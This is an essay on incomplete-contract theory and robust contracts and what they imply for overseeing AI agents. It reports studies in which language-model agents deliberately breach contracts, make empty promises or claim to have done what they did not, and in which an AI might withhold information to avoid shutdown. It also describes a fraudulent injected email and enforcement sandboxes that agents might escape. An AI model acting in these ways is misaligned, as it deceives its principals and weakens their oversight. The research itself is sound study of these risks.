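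In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) began from Simon's definition and asked how much the right to give orders is worth. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The projects look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them, and at least one would be very bad, so nobody picks one at random. A boss who has studied them picks her favourite. If only the subordinate has, she approves his recommendation, provided his favourite tends to be good for her too.

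Let *E* be the probability that the boss learns the facts, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. The subordinate has real authority when only he learns the facts, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, the boss decides 20% of the time and the subordinate 72%, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act. The boss could overrule the subordinate every time, but would usually have no reason to.

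Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her. If his favourite is worth 60 to her on average, she can expect about 63. If his is worth only 10 to her, she can expect about 27. She has the same formal right in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how far their interests agree.

She could study the projects more closely herself, but that would take her time and give him less reason to study them. If his favourite project is worth *b* to him, learning the facts brings him *b* only when she is ignorant, so his incentive to learn is proportional to (1 − *E*)*b*. Aghion and Tirole therefore thought that a principal may sometimes gain by giving the agent the formal right as well, even though he will then choose his favourite when she knows of something better. A boss with too many matters to supervise loses real authority even if she wants to keep it.

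Buying the mine protected the plant's owner because he knew which coal he wanted. If he could not tell clean coal from dirty, he would have to rely on the manager's word, and his right to give orders would protect him only as far as her interests matched his. If their interests were opposed, he might do best to refuse all her proposals, which would prevent harm but also get nothing done. A formal right to control a better-informed agent therefore gives less control than it appears to.

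Researchers had usually modelled how an AI system that people can switch off responds to the interventions it has observed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that if such a system acts strategically, its behaviour may also depend on how much it expects the operator to know, and that it may gain by withholding information she needs to decide well when to switch it off.

### Contracting on payoffs instead of events

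The plant's owner refuses to buy the boiler because he expects to get back 25 on an outlay of 30. He can foresee his payoffs even though he cannot foresee the trouble with ash. Maskin and Tirole (1999) used this point in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, people who can attach probabilities to their future payoffs can do as well as if they could describe every event in advance. In the models that economists had used to explain ownership, a clever enough contract would therefore make ownership unnecessary.

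They gave a simple example, without the numbers used here. A buyer will need one good, but nobody knows yet what it will be. The right good will be worth 50 to her, and any other will be worth nothing. The parties agree on a price of 49 without describing the good. When the time comes, the seller describes a good, and the buyer either accepts it and pays or rejects it and pays nothing. She will accept only the right one, so he has an incentive to offer it. If 49 seems too generous to the seller, he can pay her something when they sign.

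Other cases require a way to reveal facts that both parties know but neither can prove, such as the mine's cost of supplying coal. Maskin and Tirole used fines for this, and Hart describes a version for the mine. The manager announces her cost. The plant's owner can accept the figure, which determines what he pays her, or challenge it by naming a lower one. If he challenges it, she pays a large fine, say 100, to a third party. She then chooses whether to supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures. If she supplies it, the plant's owner receives the 100. If she refuses, he also pays the third party 100.

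Suppose the coal supplier's cost is really 20 and she claims it is 30. The plant's owner challenges her and names 20, so the test price is 25. She owes the fine either way, and supplying the coal earns her 5, so she supplies it. Nobody with a cost of 30 would sell at 25, so the sale shows that she lied. If her cost really is 30, she refuses to sell, and he pays for a false challenge. Since both of them can work this out beforehand, she tells the truth, he accepts her figure, and nobody pays a fine.

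In the procedure used for the general theorem, one party announces which actions are possible and what each would be worth to both parties. The other can challenge the announcement by naming a missing action or by offering a choice that would expose a false value. Maskin and Tirole also found a much shorter procedure, in which one party proposes a single action and the other accepts it because both know what a challenge would lead to.

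The theorem has exceptions. Suppose that effort makes a worker more likely to produce a good widget but does not guarantee it, and that widgets come out blue if he works hard and red if he does not. An employer who knew this in advance could pay him for blue widgets, and a hard worker would run no risk. If nobody foresaw the colours, the contract has to reward quality, and a hard worker can lose money through bad luck. A system of challenges cannot bring out the colour later, because nobody cares about it for its own sake and so it does not affect what either party would choose. Unforeseen contingencies can therefore do harm by depriving people of evidence they would have used.

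### Renegotiation and small errors

Renegotiation may undo the threats in these contracts. In the earlier example of a buyer who needs an unknown good, the seller might still have to make it, at a cost of 20. If the buyer accepts the right good, she pays 49 and gains 1. If she rejects it, the contract leaves them with no trade and they give up a joint gain of 30, so both would want a new deal. If they split the 30 equally, she pays 35 and gains 15, so she does better by first rejecting the good she needs. Fines have a similar weakness, because the two parties would rather share 100 than hand it to an outsider.

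Ilya Segal used renegotiation to strengthen the theory of incomplete contracts, as did Hart and Moore in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999). According to Hart, their results hold only if neither party minds risk, the contract cannot involve third parties, and the parties can always renegotiate.

Maskin and Tirole replied that rational people could stop themselves from renegotiating by registering the contract publicly and adding a clause that awards a large sum to whichever of them reports a second contract. Neither could then trust the other to keep a second contract secret. If the party who would pay the fine dislikes risk even slightly, a gamble can replace it. A coin toss for an enormous sum can frighten that party and still be worth nothing to the other, because its average value is zero. Hart admits he is uncomfortable with the assumptions that he, Moore and Segal needed.

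The fines also depend on each side being certain of the facts, and certain that the other is too. Hart mentions an objection by Philippe Aghion and four coauthors, who showed in 2012 that such mechanisms can fail when this shared certainty is slightly incomplete. For example, the plant's owner may have good but imperfect information that the manager's cost is 20. When she claims 30, he has to ask why she would risk the fine, and he may conclude that she has noticed something he missed. If he then keeps quiet, she profits from lying. This seems more damaging to long-range plans than renegotiation does, because two parties can make a contract harder to change but can't easily become certain of the same facts in a situation neither has seen before.

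Hart knew of nobody who had used such a mechanism in the 18 years after Maskin and Tirole published theirs. He concluded that people are not fully rational. He did not blame the courts, because he thought intelligent judges would have learned to enforce these contracts if the contracts worked.

Maskin and Tirole did not recommend their mechanisms for practical use. They wanted to know whether economists could consistently assume that people are clever enough to anticipate hold-up but unable to contract around it. Tirole (1999) describes a tension between assuming rationality and assuming that contracts are costly to write. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin (2002) accepts what economists had learned about ownership and disputes only its foundations. This position is reasonable because people do rely on ownership rather than on the mechanisms, even though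 the theorem shows that unforeseen events alone do not explain why.

### When nobody can foresee the payoffs

Maskin and Tirole's theorem does not help people who cannot say how much is at stake. If the well under the kitchen could bring down the house, the homeowner faces a loss larger than any she considered, and a contract written in terms of payoffs would not have included it. The parties also wouldn't know how large to set the fine, which has to exceed anything a liar could gain. Amador and colleagues' saver had the same difficulty setting her savings floor.

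The argument for giving control to a particular party becomes weaker too, since it relied on comparing a gain of 20 with a loss of 8. But a control right still works when nobody can calculate who ought to hold it. If the homeowner has the right to decide about anything the builder finds under the floor, somebody can act on the day he finds the well. This may be the best argument for residual control rights in very long plans, although it is not the one in Grossman, Hart and Moore's models, where the parties can always estimate their payoffs. However, whoever holds the right may use it badly in a situation that nobody considered when assigning it. The parties could instead choose the contract whose worst possible result is best. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) surveys this method among others.

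### Contracts as reference points

In 2008, Hart and Moore changed their approach and proposed that people use a contract as a reference point for judging whether the other side is treating them fairly. Someone who feels unfairly treated may meet the contract's terms but do the job less well, which Hart and Moore call shading. For example, a builder who resents his pay might stop mentioning the problems he notices.

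Suppose a good is worth 20 to a buyer and will cost the seller either 10 or 16 to make. Both will see the cost, but neither can prove it. If they fix the price at 10, they cannot trade when the cost is 16. If they let the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16, they can always trade. But when the cost is 10, the buyer will pay only 10, and the seller will feel cheated of the other 6. Hart and Moore assume that the seller then shades performance enough to cost the buyer a fraction θ of that 6.

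Let π be the probability of the high cost. The buyer's expected payoff is 10(1 − π) with the fixed price and (10 − 6θ)(1 − π) + 4π with the flexible one. If π is 0.2, these are 8 and 8.8 − 4.8θ, so the fixed price is better whenever θ is more than one sixth. Discretion hurts the buyer here because the seller resents how the buyer uses it, whereas in Barro and Gordon's model the harm came from people expecting the central bank to use it.

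Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory on students in Zurich. A typical session had 14 buyers and 14 sellers and lasted 15 rounds. In each round the computer formed new groups of two buyers and two sellers. A product of normal quality was worth 140 to the buyer, and one of low quality was worth 100. Normal quality cost the seller 20 with probability 0.8, and 80 otherwise. Low quality cost 5 more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

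Each buyer offered either a fixed price or a range of prices, from which the buyer would choose after both sides had seen the cost. The two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, which set either the fixed price or the bottom of the range. The bidding started at 35, and the top of the range was always 140. With a fixed price, trade took place only when the cost was low. Anyone who did not trade received 10.

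Buyers earned more with a fixed price than with a flexible one. If everyone had cared only about money, both auctions would have ended at 35, and buyers would have chosen the flexible price every time, because it would have earned them an average of 93, compared with 86 for the fixed price.

| Average result | Fixed price | Flexible price |
|---|---|---|
| Price set by the auction | 40.7 | 40.2 |
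| Price paid when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Buyer's profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

When the cost was low, buyers with flexible contracts paid about 11 more than the auction required, yet still received low quality about four times as often as buyers with fixed-price contracts. Buyers chose the fixed price half the time, with its share rising from 38% in the first round to 56% in the last.

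Every seller worked under both kinds of contract, so the difference did not come from more resentful people taking the flexible ones. Of the 68 sellers, 27 never shaded and 24 shaded only under flexible contracts. Ten clearly contradicted the theory, and the other seven came close to fitting it.

When Fehr and colleagues lowered the top of the range from 140 to 95, sellers shaded less. In another version, they replaced the auction with a random draw from the prices that earlier auctions had produced. Sellers then shaded significantly more under fixed prices, although the prices were no lower. Sellers seem to have accepted a poor price more readily when they had competed for it. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder return to this finding in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*.

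Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that different parameters, such as a greater chance of high costs, could easily have made the flexible contract more profitable. The experiment is good evidence that discretion can cause resentment, but because the students knew both possible costs and their odds from the start, it did not test how people react to an event that nobody foresaw.

In the experiments reported in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2011), flexible contracts worked somewhat better when buyers could tell sellers beforehand how they planned to set the price, though some shading remained. Allowing renegotiation helped fixed-price contracts more. Buyers could offer a new price when the cost turned out to be high, so trade took place whether the cost was high or low.

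Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart extended the theory to contracts that people renew. If little has changed, the old terms make it easy to agree on new ones. After a large change, each side may still judge fairness by the old terms, and they may fail to agree on a new contract even when both would gain from it.

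## How courts, norms and software fill and enforce incomplete contracts

When the builder finds the disused well, he and the homeowner may not have agreed on what to do about it or on who holds the residual control rights. A court can still add implied terms, which are unwritten obligations that a judge treats as part of the bargain. The customs of the building trade may settle whether he should stop work and call her. He may also treat her fairly because he wants her to recommend him to the neighbours. AI researchers have begun to ask whether software agents can rely on similar supports or need stricter ones.

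### How people fill the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement is incomplete, though it looks complete, because neither side meant the buyer to pay for rotten peas or the farmer to deliver after a hurricane had destroyed the crop. A judge can read both exceptions into the agreement.

American courts also read a duty of good faith into every contract. Roughly, neither side may use a gap in the contract to take away what the other bargained for. If the last payment depends on the homeowner being satisfied with her kitchen, she can't claim to be dissatisfied just to keep the money.

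*Elegant Models, Empirical Pictures, and the Complexities of Contract*, an essay by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, describes a traditional model of contract law in which people draft their agreements carefully and rely on courts for the rest. In this model, the courts' tasks include interpreting the parties' words, filling gaps from the customs of the commercial community, and providing a remedy if somebody fails to perform.

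Companies seem to use the courts much less than this model suggests. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) drew on interviews with business people and lawyers. Legal departments drafted contracts but rarely looked at them again when disputes arose. Companies adjusted their obligations without checking the original terms, and dealt with breaches without suing or threatening to sue. The economist Oliver Williamson, quoted in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay* (Klein, 2013), took these findings to mean that people settle contractual disputes and ambiguities more often by private arrangement than in court.

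A supplier who hopes for next year's order has a good reason to replace a faulty part, whatever the contract requires. The contract is still useful, though. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued in 1931 that a contract provides a rough guide to a working relationship and a last resort when the relationship breaks down. The homeowner will probably never buy another kitchen, so she has more use for the last resort than two companies that trade every month.

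### A reward function as a contract

Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a human mover whose contract covers only boxes, but who still walks around a vase that nobody mentioned. A rule against breaking vases would not be enough for a robot, because the vase's importance depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody will care about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery, it matters again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's values into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

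Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building a system that can predict how a community would judge an action in the circumstances and counts expected disapproval as a loss. People do both. A mover who breaks a vase may fear a bill or a bad reputation, but she would also feel guilty if nobody was watching. Fines and lost business are hard to apply to a robot, so they look for an artificial counterpart to guilt. This differs from learning one user's preferences, because a community's norms emerge from how its members treat each other.

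AI designers could also borrow from the theory of ownership, in which a firm's owner has reason to care about everything that affects its profits. A company could reward a photo-tagging system partly for the growth of its social network and for avoiding bad publicity, as well as for accurate tags. An offensive tag would then lower the system's reward even if no one had thought to forbid it. These broader measures would also miss some problems, but probably different ones.

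### What courts and norms presuppose

Courts and reputation may not deter an AI agent from breaking a contract, because the agent may have nothing to lose and others may not recognise it next time. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, point out that the law doesn't generally recognise such an agent as a person liable for a breach, and that a legal duty alone would not give it a reason to care. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, note that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may not have a lasting reputation.

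The company that runs the agent may still be liable, which gives it a reason to choose and instruct the agent well. That incentive helps the other party only as far as the company can control what the agent does.

Norms also require the people they govern to understand them. An agent built on a language model can read a contract and often explain what would breach it, which was much harder for the systems of 2018. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked for agents that both understand a norm and give it weight when they would gain by breaking it.

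### Leaving compliance to the agent

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested this with three language models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol. One agent played a caterer and another a customer. They had up to 50 rounds to negotiate dishes, prices, deliveries and payments, then 11 weeks, alternating between payment and production, to carry out the contract. In most of the six versions of the game, chance affected ingredient prices, spoilage and lost deliveries, and only the caterer could see these problems.

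The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left at least one party worse off than having no contract. In one of the most uncertain versions, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides. None of the contracts contained a contingency clause, such as permission to make up a shortfall the following week. The agents included such clauses when Sajja and Zimmermann encouraged them to, but the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

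To study performance separately, Sajja and Zimmermann wrote 180 contracts of their own and ran 4,860 games. In some, each model faced a program that keeps the contract until the other side breaks it. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of these games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, usually because it withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived. Claude Opus 5 broke 42% of its contracts as a caterer. A program designed to comply failed in under 3% of its games as the caterer.

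Difficulty doesn't explain these breaches. In the versions with chance events, the models broke contracts about as often when a careful caterer could keep them 95% of the time as when it could keep them only 55% of the time. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, done partly by a language model, classed about 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate.

The instructions explain much of the breach rate. Sajja and Zimmermann had told the agents only to maximize their own payoffs, in a game with no court and no later dealings, so keeping the last payment was profitable. When Sajja and Zimmermann told the agents not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same party again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

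But these instructions came from the agent's own side, and the other party would normally be unable to see them. An owner may also gain by leaving them out. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol earned an average of 366 without them, while a program that complied earned 344.

Software can instead carry out the promises automatically. Wyse and colleagues had two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares, paying for each square with a chip of its colour. One player had red chips and the other blue, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. Six older or smaller models failed to make 32% of the promised payments on average. The rate was 1% for Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

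The players could also negotiate a contract before they moved. In one version, a separate model turned their agreement into a list of squares and who would pay for each, and the game made the payments automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language. At each move, the separate model reread the negotiation to check whether the agreement covered that move, and if it did, the game made the payment.

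On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with the list, and only 46% with the ordinary-language agreement. The game enforced both kinds of contract, so broken contracts don't explain the difference. Both kinds covered about 2.6 of the four squares players needed per game, so players still had to trade for the rest. Players with ordinary-language agreements proposed only about half as many of these extra deals. When they refused one, they cited the contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with a list. Players with ordinary-language agreements seem to have overestimated what their contract covered.

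Both players can see every square of the board at the start, so they can list every payment they will need. Wyse and colleagues suggest that precise contracts may do worse when people can't foresee every outcome.

An agent may also promise something it has no means of doing. A chatbot that runs only when its user writes cannot keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, sent models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions, in five setups with different tools. When the models had no tools and no description of their own setup, four small open models promised something that could not happen in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have already done what was asked in another 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%.

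GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, kept its failure rate to 4.4%, mostly by openly declining such requests. It also judged the replies, including its own, so the comparison may be biased. The judging process flagged too many replies as failures, but after correcting for this, Tang and colleagues still put the small models' failure rate at 31.5% or higher.

They tried three remedies on the small models, and measured the changes in percentage points.

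| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts about the setup | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct the model to use its tools or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The last remedy works best, but it only withdraws the false promise. The user still has no reminder.

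Better models may make far fewer empty promises, and an operator can detect many of the rest by checking whether the agent has the tools to keep them. Deliberate breach is harder to deal with, because three leading models broke contracts they could have kept, and the other party had to depend on instructions it couldn't see. Automatic payment removed that dependence in the board game, but only for the terms the players had thought to list. Someone who hires another company's agent therefore has reason to want enforcement that doesn't rely on the agent and covers more than a fixed list of payments.

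### A proof for every action

Ciliberto and colleagues propose a mechanism of this kind. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The family also deposits €300, which goes to the agency once the nights are booked and the visa is granted. The family gets the money back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

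The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed software environment whose code both parties can check. The Airlock holds the passport and the deposit. The agent can affect the outside world only by sending the Airlock a request to use one of the contract's tools, such as the one that books a room.

1. The Airlock shows the agent a view of the current state, which may leave out private details such as the contents of the passport.
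2. The agent picks a tool and an input, and supplies a proof that the contract's clauses will hold throughout the action.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to establish, so the agent cannot substitute something easier.
4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise it does nothing and returns an error message, and the agent can try again.
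5. Between the agent's actions, the Airlock runs a control step of its own, which can wait, correct a problem or end the contract.

Let *C*(*s*) mean that the clauses hold in state *s*. Each tool comes with a description *D*, where *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that an action with input *i*, starting in state *s*, might pass through state *s*′. The agent sees only the view, so it has to consider every state *s* that matches the view and satisfies *C* while the contract is running. For each one it must prove that

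*D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds for at least one *s*′, and *C*(*s*′) holds for every such *s*′.

The first half rules out descriptions that do not cover the action at all. Such a description would list no possible results, so the claim that all of them satisfied the clauses would be true but worthless.

Suppose the agent has committed €900 so far and asks to book a room for at most €1,100. The total cannot exceed €2,000, so simple arithmetic proves that the budget clause will hold. If the limit on the booking were €1,101, the total might reach €2,001, and no valid proof would exist. Things may change while the agent works on its proof, so the proof must still hold after a stated number of control steps. If more steps have passed, the Airlock does not act on it.

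Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating. The agent then asks the contract's "expert", a language model whose prompt both parties fixed when they signed, to rate the hotel. The expert gives it 5, and the Airlock keeps that rating when the agent asks again. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to a strange address, and the Airlock refuses that request too. It blocks both actions without having to detect the commission or the fraud.

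The guarantee follows by induction. The contract starts only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every approved action and every control step keeps them satisfied throughout, so they hold at every moment until the contract closes. Ciliberto and colleagues proved this for every agent, including a malicious one, and checked their proofs by computer. A more capable agent still cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement, though it may find harder proofs and so get more done.

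The agent justifies one action at a time, and its proof does not concern its own reasoning or any successor it might build. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary agent is safe. Nobody has to list every permitted action either. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this with driving, where it is easy to describe a crash but hard to list every situation in which braking or steering would cause one.

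The agent may still fail to find a proof in time, since no general method can settle every statement of this kind. The guarantee does not ensure that the job gets done. If the agent never finds a proof, it books nothing and the family gets a refund. The Airlock can only guarantee that the refund starts by the deadline, because a bank might fail to complete the transfer. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to later work to measure how often agents find proofs in time and finish useful tasks.

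### What the proofs take for granted

Extending the guarantee from the Airlock's records to the world requires seven assumptions. None of them requires the agent to be honest.

| Assumption | A way it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false statement through |
| Each tool's description allows for everything that can happen during an action | An earlier charge arrives during a booking, and the description left this out |
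| The contract starts in a compliant state, and the control step preserves compliance | The control step waits too long before a deadline |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Somebody changes the input after the check |
| The records remain a true description of the world | A hotel adds a fee that the records don't show |
| Records that satisfy the clauses imply the protection that the parties want | The contract doesn't require the hotel and flight dates to match |
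| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent deletes emails directly while a tool is reading them |

The agent's abilities don't matter while the assumptions hold. But a more capable agent may be better at finding a bug in the checker or a way out of the Airlock, so the assumptions may fail sooner.

Careful design can support some of the assumptions. For example, a payment tool can record each instruction in a protected register before sending it, because the payment company might charge the account as soon as the instruction arrives. If only this tool can send instructions, the register includes every payment that could be on its way. The family can then lose no more than the register's total, provided the payment company never charges more than each instruction allows. Developers can prove such properties once and reuse the tool in many contracts, as long as they check that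 it and the other tools don't interfere with each other.

The assumption about the clauses is harder to meet. If the family forgot to require a hotel in the right city, the agent could book one 300 miles away and correctly prove that the booking respects every clause. An agent that looks for the cheapest or most profitable action is especially likely to find such gaps. A judge could fill the gap afterwards by asking what the parties must have meant, but the Airlock enforces only the clauses they signed.

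The expert can use some judgment, but only on questions that the parties assigned to it in advance. A hotel might also write its description to win a high rating. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that, before signing, the parties could use AI assistants to search for absurd outcomes that the clauses would permit. This should catch many ordinary omissions, but it would help less with unforeseen contingencies, which the assistants might also miss. If such an event falls outside the tools' descriptions, the guarantee may no longer apply, and the Airlock might not detect this.

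Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to record who is responsible for each assumption that nobody can prove. A payment company might promise to respect its limits, and a hotel might promise to honour its reservations. If nobody will take responsibility for an assumption, the parties can record that they accept the risk. If the hotel breaks its promise, the family will need a deposit, insurance or a court.

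## Guarantees that hold whatever the agent can do

The Airlock can check every action because somebody has described beforehand what each tool does. Many principals cannot check actions at all. For example, an orchard owner who lives in another city may see only the crop that her farmer delivers at the end of the season, and he may know methods she has never heard of. If she pays him a share of the crop, she can still be sure of a minimum return, whatever those methods are.

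*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) derives the best guarantee available to a principal in the owner's position. The owner knows at least one thing the farmer could do, but has no probabilities for the rest. She therefore uses the worst-case criterion, judging each plan by the least it yields over every possibility she has not ruled out. Planners also apply this criterion to public works.

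### A share of the output

Suppose the owner knows that the farmer can grow a crop worth 100 by ordinary methods, and that he would do the work for as little as 25. She offers him half the crop. Ordinary methods would earn him 50 and leave him 25 ahead, so he will switch to another method only if it leaves him at least 25 ahead. Even if that method takes no effort, his half of the crop must be worth at least 25 on average, and her half is worth the same.

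The reasoning works for any share α. If the known method yields *y* on average at a cost of *c*, it leaves the farmer α*y* − *c* ahead, and he will not accept an average payment below that. The owner keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit she pays him. Her guarantee is therefore

((1 − α)/α)(α*y* − *c*) = (1 − α)*y* − ((1 − α)/α)*c*.

In the example, this is (1 − α)·100 − ((1 − α)/α)·25. A larger share for him leaves her less of each crop, while a smaller one gives him less reason to reject a method that produces very little. The best share is α = √(*c*/*y*) = √(25/100) = 1/2.

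| Farmer's share | What the known method earns him, after effort | Crop from the worst unknown method | Owner's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 55 | 68.8 | 13.8 |

The worst unknown method for the owner is one that takes the farmer no effort. Suppose the farmer has a half share and discovers that the trees produce a crop worth 50 if he leaves them alone. His half is worth 25, so he is as well off as if he had worked, and if the crop is worth slightly more than 50, he will stop working. The owner then gets about 25, so she cannot count on more than the formula gives.

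If the farmer knows only ordinary methods, she gets 50. If she had been certain of this, she could have offered him a quarter of the crop and kept 75, so the guarantee costs her 25. But it doesn't weaken as the farmer becomes more capable. If he invents a method that yields 400 at a cost of 60, he will use it, and she will get 200.

Carroll showed that the best contract is the same even if the farmer has at most one method the owner doesn't know about. Offering several contracts and letting the farmer choose according to what he knows doesn't help her either. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* describes a similar result for an expert hired to gather information. The best guarantee again comes from paying the expert a fraction of what a decision based on the report earns, with some adjustments.

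### Why other contracts guarantee less

Instead of a share, the owner could offer a bonus of 50 for any crop worth at least 80. Ordinary methods would again leave the farmer 25 ahead. But he might know a careless method that costs him nothing and produces a crop worth 80 slightly more than half the time, and no crop otherwise. It earns him slightly more than 25 on average, so he prefers it. The crop is then worth about 40 on average, which leaves the owner with only about 15 after paying the bonus.

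She can improve on the bonus by offering a share that pays the farmer at least as much as the bonus for every size of crop. A share of 5/8 pays 50 for a crop of 80, and more than the bonus for a crop of 100. The known method now gives the farmer a net gain of 37.5, so he will not choose a method that pays him less. Since she keeps 3/8 of the crop, or 0.6 for each unit she pays him, she is guaranteed at least 22.5. Reducing the share to a half raises her guarantee to 25.

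Carroll's proof does the same for any contract. On a graph of pay against output, it finds the average output and pay that are worst for the principal, then draws a straight line through that point that never falls below the contract. If she pays according to the line, the agent's known action earns him at least as much as before. The line also fixes how much she keeps when he earns that amount, so her guarantee is at least as good. If the line includes a payment for producing nothing, she can drop it and pay him only a fixed share of the output, because a payment he receives in every case does not affect his choice.

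The result helps explain why so many real contracts pay a simple percentage, although textbook models often recommend something more complicated. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested in 1987 that percentage contracts are popular because they are robust, but suspected that no traditional model with known probabilities could show this properly.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

First, the farmer must care enough about the payment to turn down a method that leaves him worse off. A farmer who loves rare pears might plant them even if they sell badly. Carroll's model can allow for such private benefits if the owner knows how large they may be. If an unknown method might be worth up to 11 to the farmer for its own sake, the owner's best offer is a 60% share, which guarantees her 16. If it might be worth 75, which is all the surplus that ordinary methods create, no contract guarantees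 her anything. Carroll says the model does not suit an agent who might be able to steal all the output. Some agents may not want the payment at all, and a very capable agent may find many private uses for the principal's property, so she will struggle to estimate the most they could be worth to it.

Second, the owner must measure the output accurately. If the farmer can rig the scales so that a worthless crop appears to be worth 60, he collects 30 and the owner loses 30. Greater skill makes this problem worse, because an agent that understands the measuring equipment better than the owner does can find errors she would never notice.

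The scales may also be accurate but measure only part of what the owner values. Suppose the farmer can strip the orchard for a crop worth 60, at no cost to himself, in a way that ruins trees worth 80. He earns 30, which is better than 25, so he does it. The owner receives 30 in fruit and loses 80 in trees, even though she got the return on the fruit that her contract guaranteed.

Holmström and Milgrom studied this problem in 1991. As with the school that pays teachers by test scores, the owner may do better to weaken the incentive, or even to pay a fixed wage and rely on the farmer's other reasons to work. This conflicts with Carroll's advice. In the orchard example, a share of 25% or less guarantees the owner nothing, because the known method then leaves the farmer no better off than doing nothing. So an owner who cares about both the fruit and the trees has to find a way to measure the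 trees, or keep the land under her own control.

Third, output must have a known floor, which is zero in the example. Suppose a new spray costs the farmer nothing and produces a crop worth 100 six times in ten, but otherwise poisons the land and leaves the owner with a bill for 200. On average, he earns 30 because he doesn't share the bill, and she loses 50. If she knows the worst possible loss, she can pay him a share of everything above it, which gives him a reason to avoid disaster. With the example's numbers, this leaves her a positive guarantee only if the worst loss is below about 56. If it is larger, she does better by the worst-case criterion not to hire him. This seems the most serious of the three difficulties for a very capable agent, because the principal would have to know the most harm it could do without knowing how it might do it.

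The floor on output matters because Carroll assumes that the farmer's pay cannot fall below a fixed minimum. If he could pay the owner and bear losses himself, she could sell him the whole crop in advance for 75. She would then have 75 whatever he did, and he would have every reason to work well. But an agent who can cause enormous damage usually cannot pay for it.

### Drawing the share at random

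Carroll compared only contracts that the owner chooses without randomizing. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that the owner can usually get a better guarantee by choosing the share at random.

Suppose the owner tosses a coin to decide whether the farmer gets 50% or 40% of the crop. If she offered only 40%, the worst unknown method for her would produce a crop of 37.5 at no cost to the farmer, leaving her 22.5. If she offered only 50%, the worst would produce a crop of 50 at no cost, leaving her 25. A farmer who has both methods will use the second whichever share he gets, because it pays him more and neither costs him anything. The owner then gets 25 if his share is 50% and 30 if it is 40%, an average of 27.5. Her average cannot fall below this even if the methods have costs.

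*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best lottery still offers the farmer a plain share every time, because replacing each contract in any lottery with a suitable share never lowers the guarantee. In the example, the owner draws a share between zero and about 62%, with larger shares more likely, and her guarantee rises from 25 to about 38.2. The gain is proportionally greater when the known method is barely worthwhile. If the effort cost 81 instead of 25, a fixed share would guarantee 1, and the best lottery about 4.7.

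This works only if the farmer's methods exist before the draw. If he can see his share and then invent the method that suits it best, she is back to 25. That assumption seems reasonable for a farmer whose skills depend on his training and equipment, but less so for an agent that can develop new methods quickly after reading its contract.

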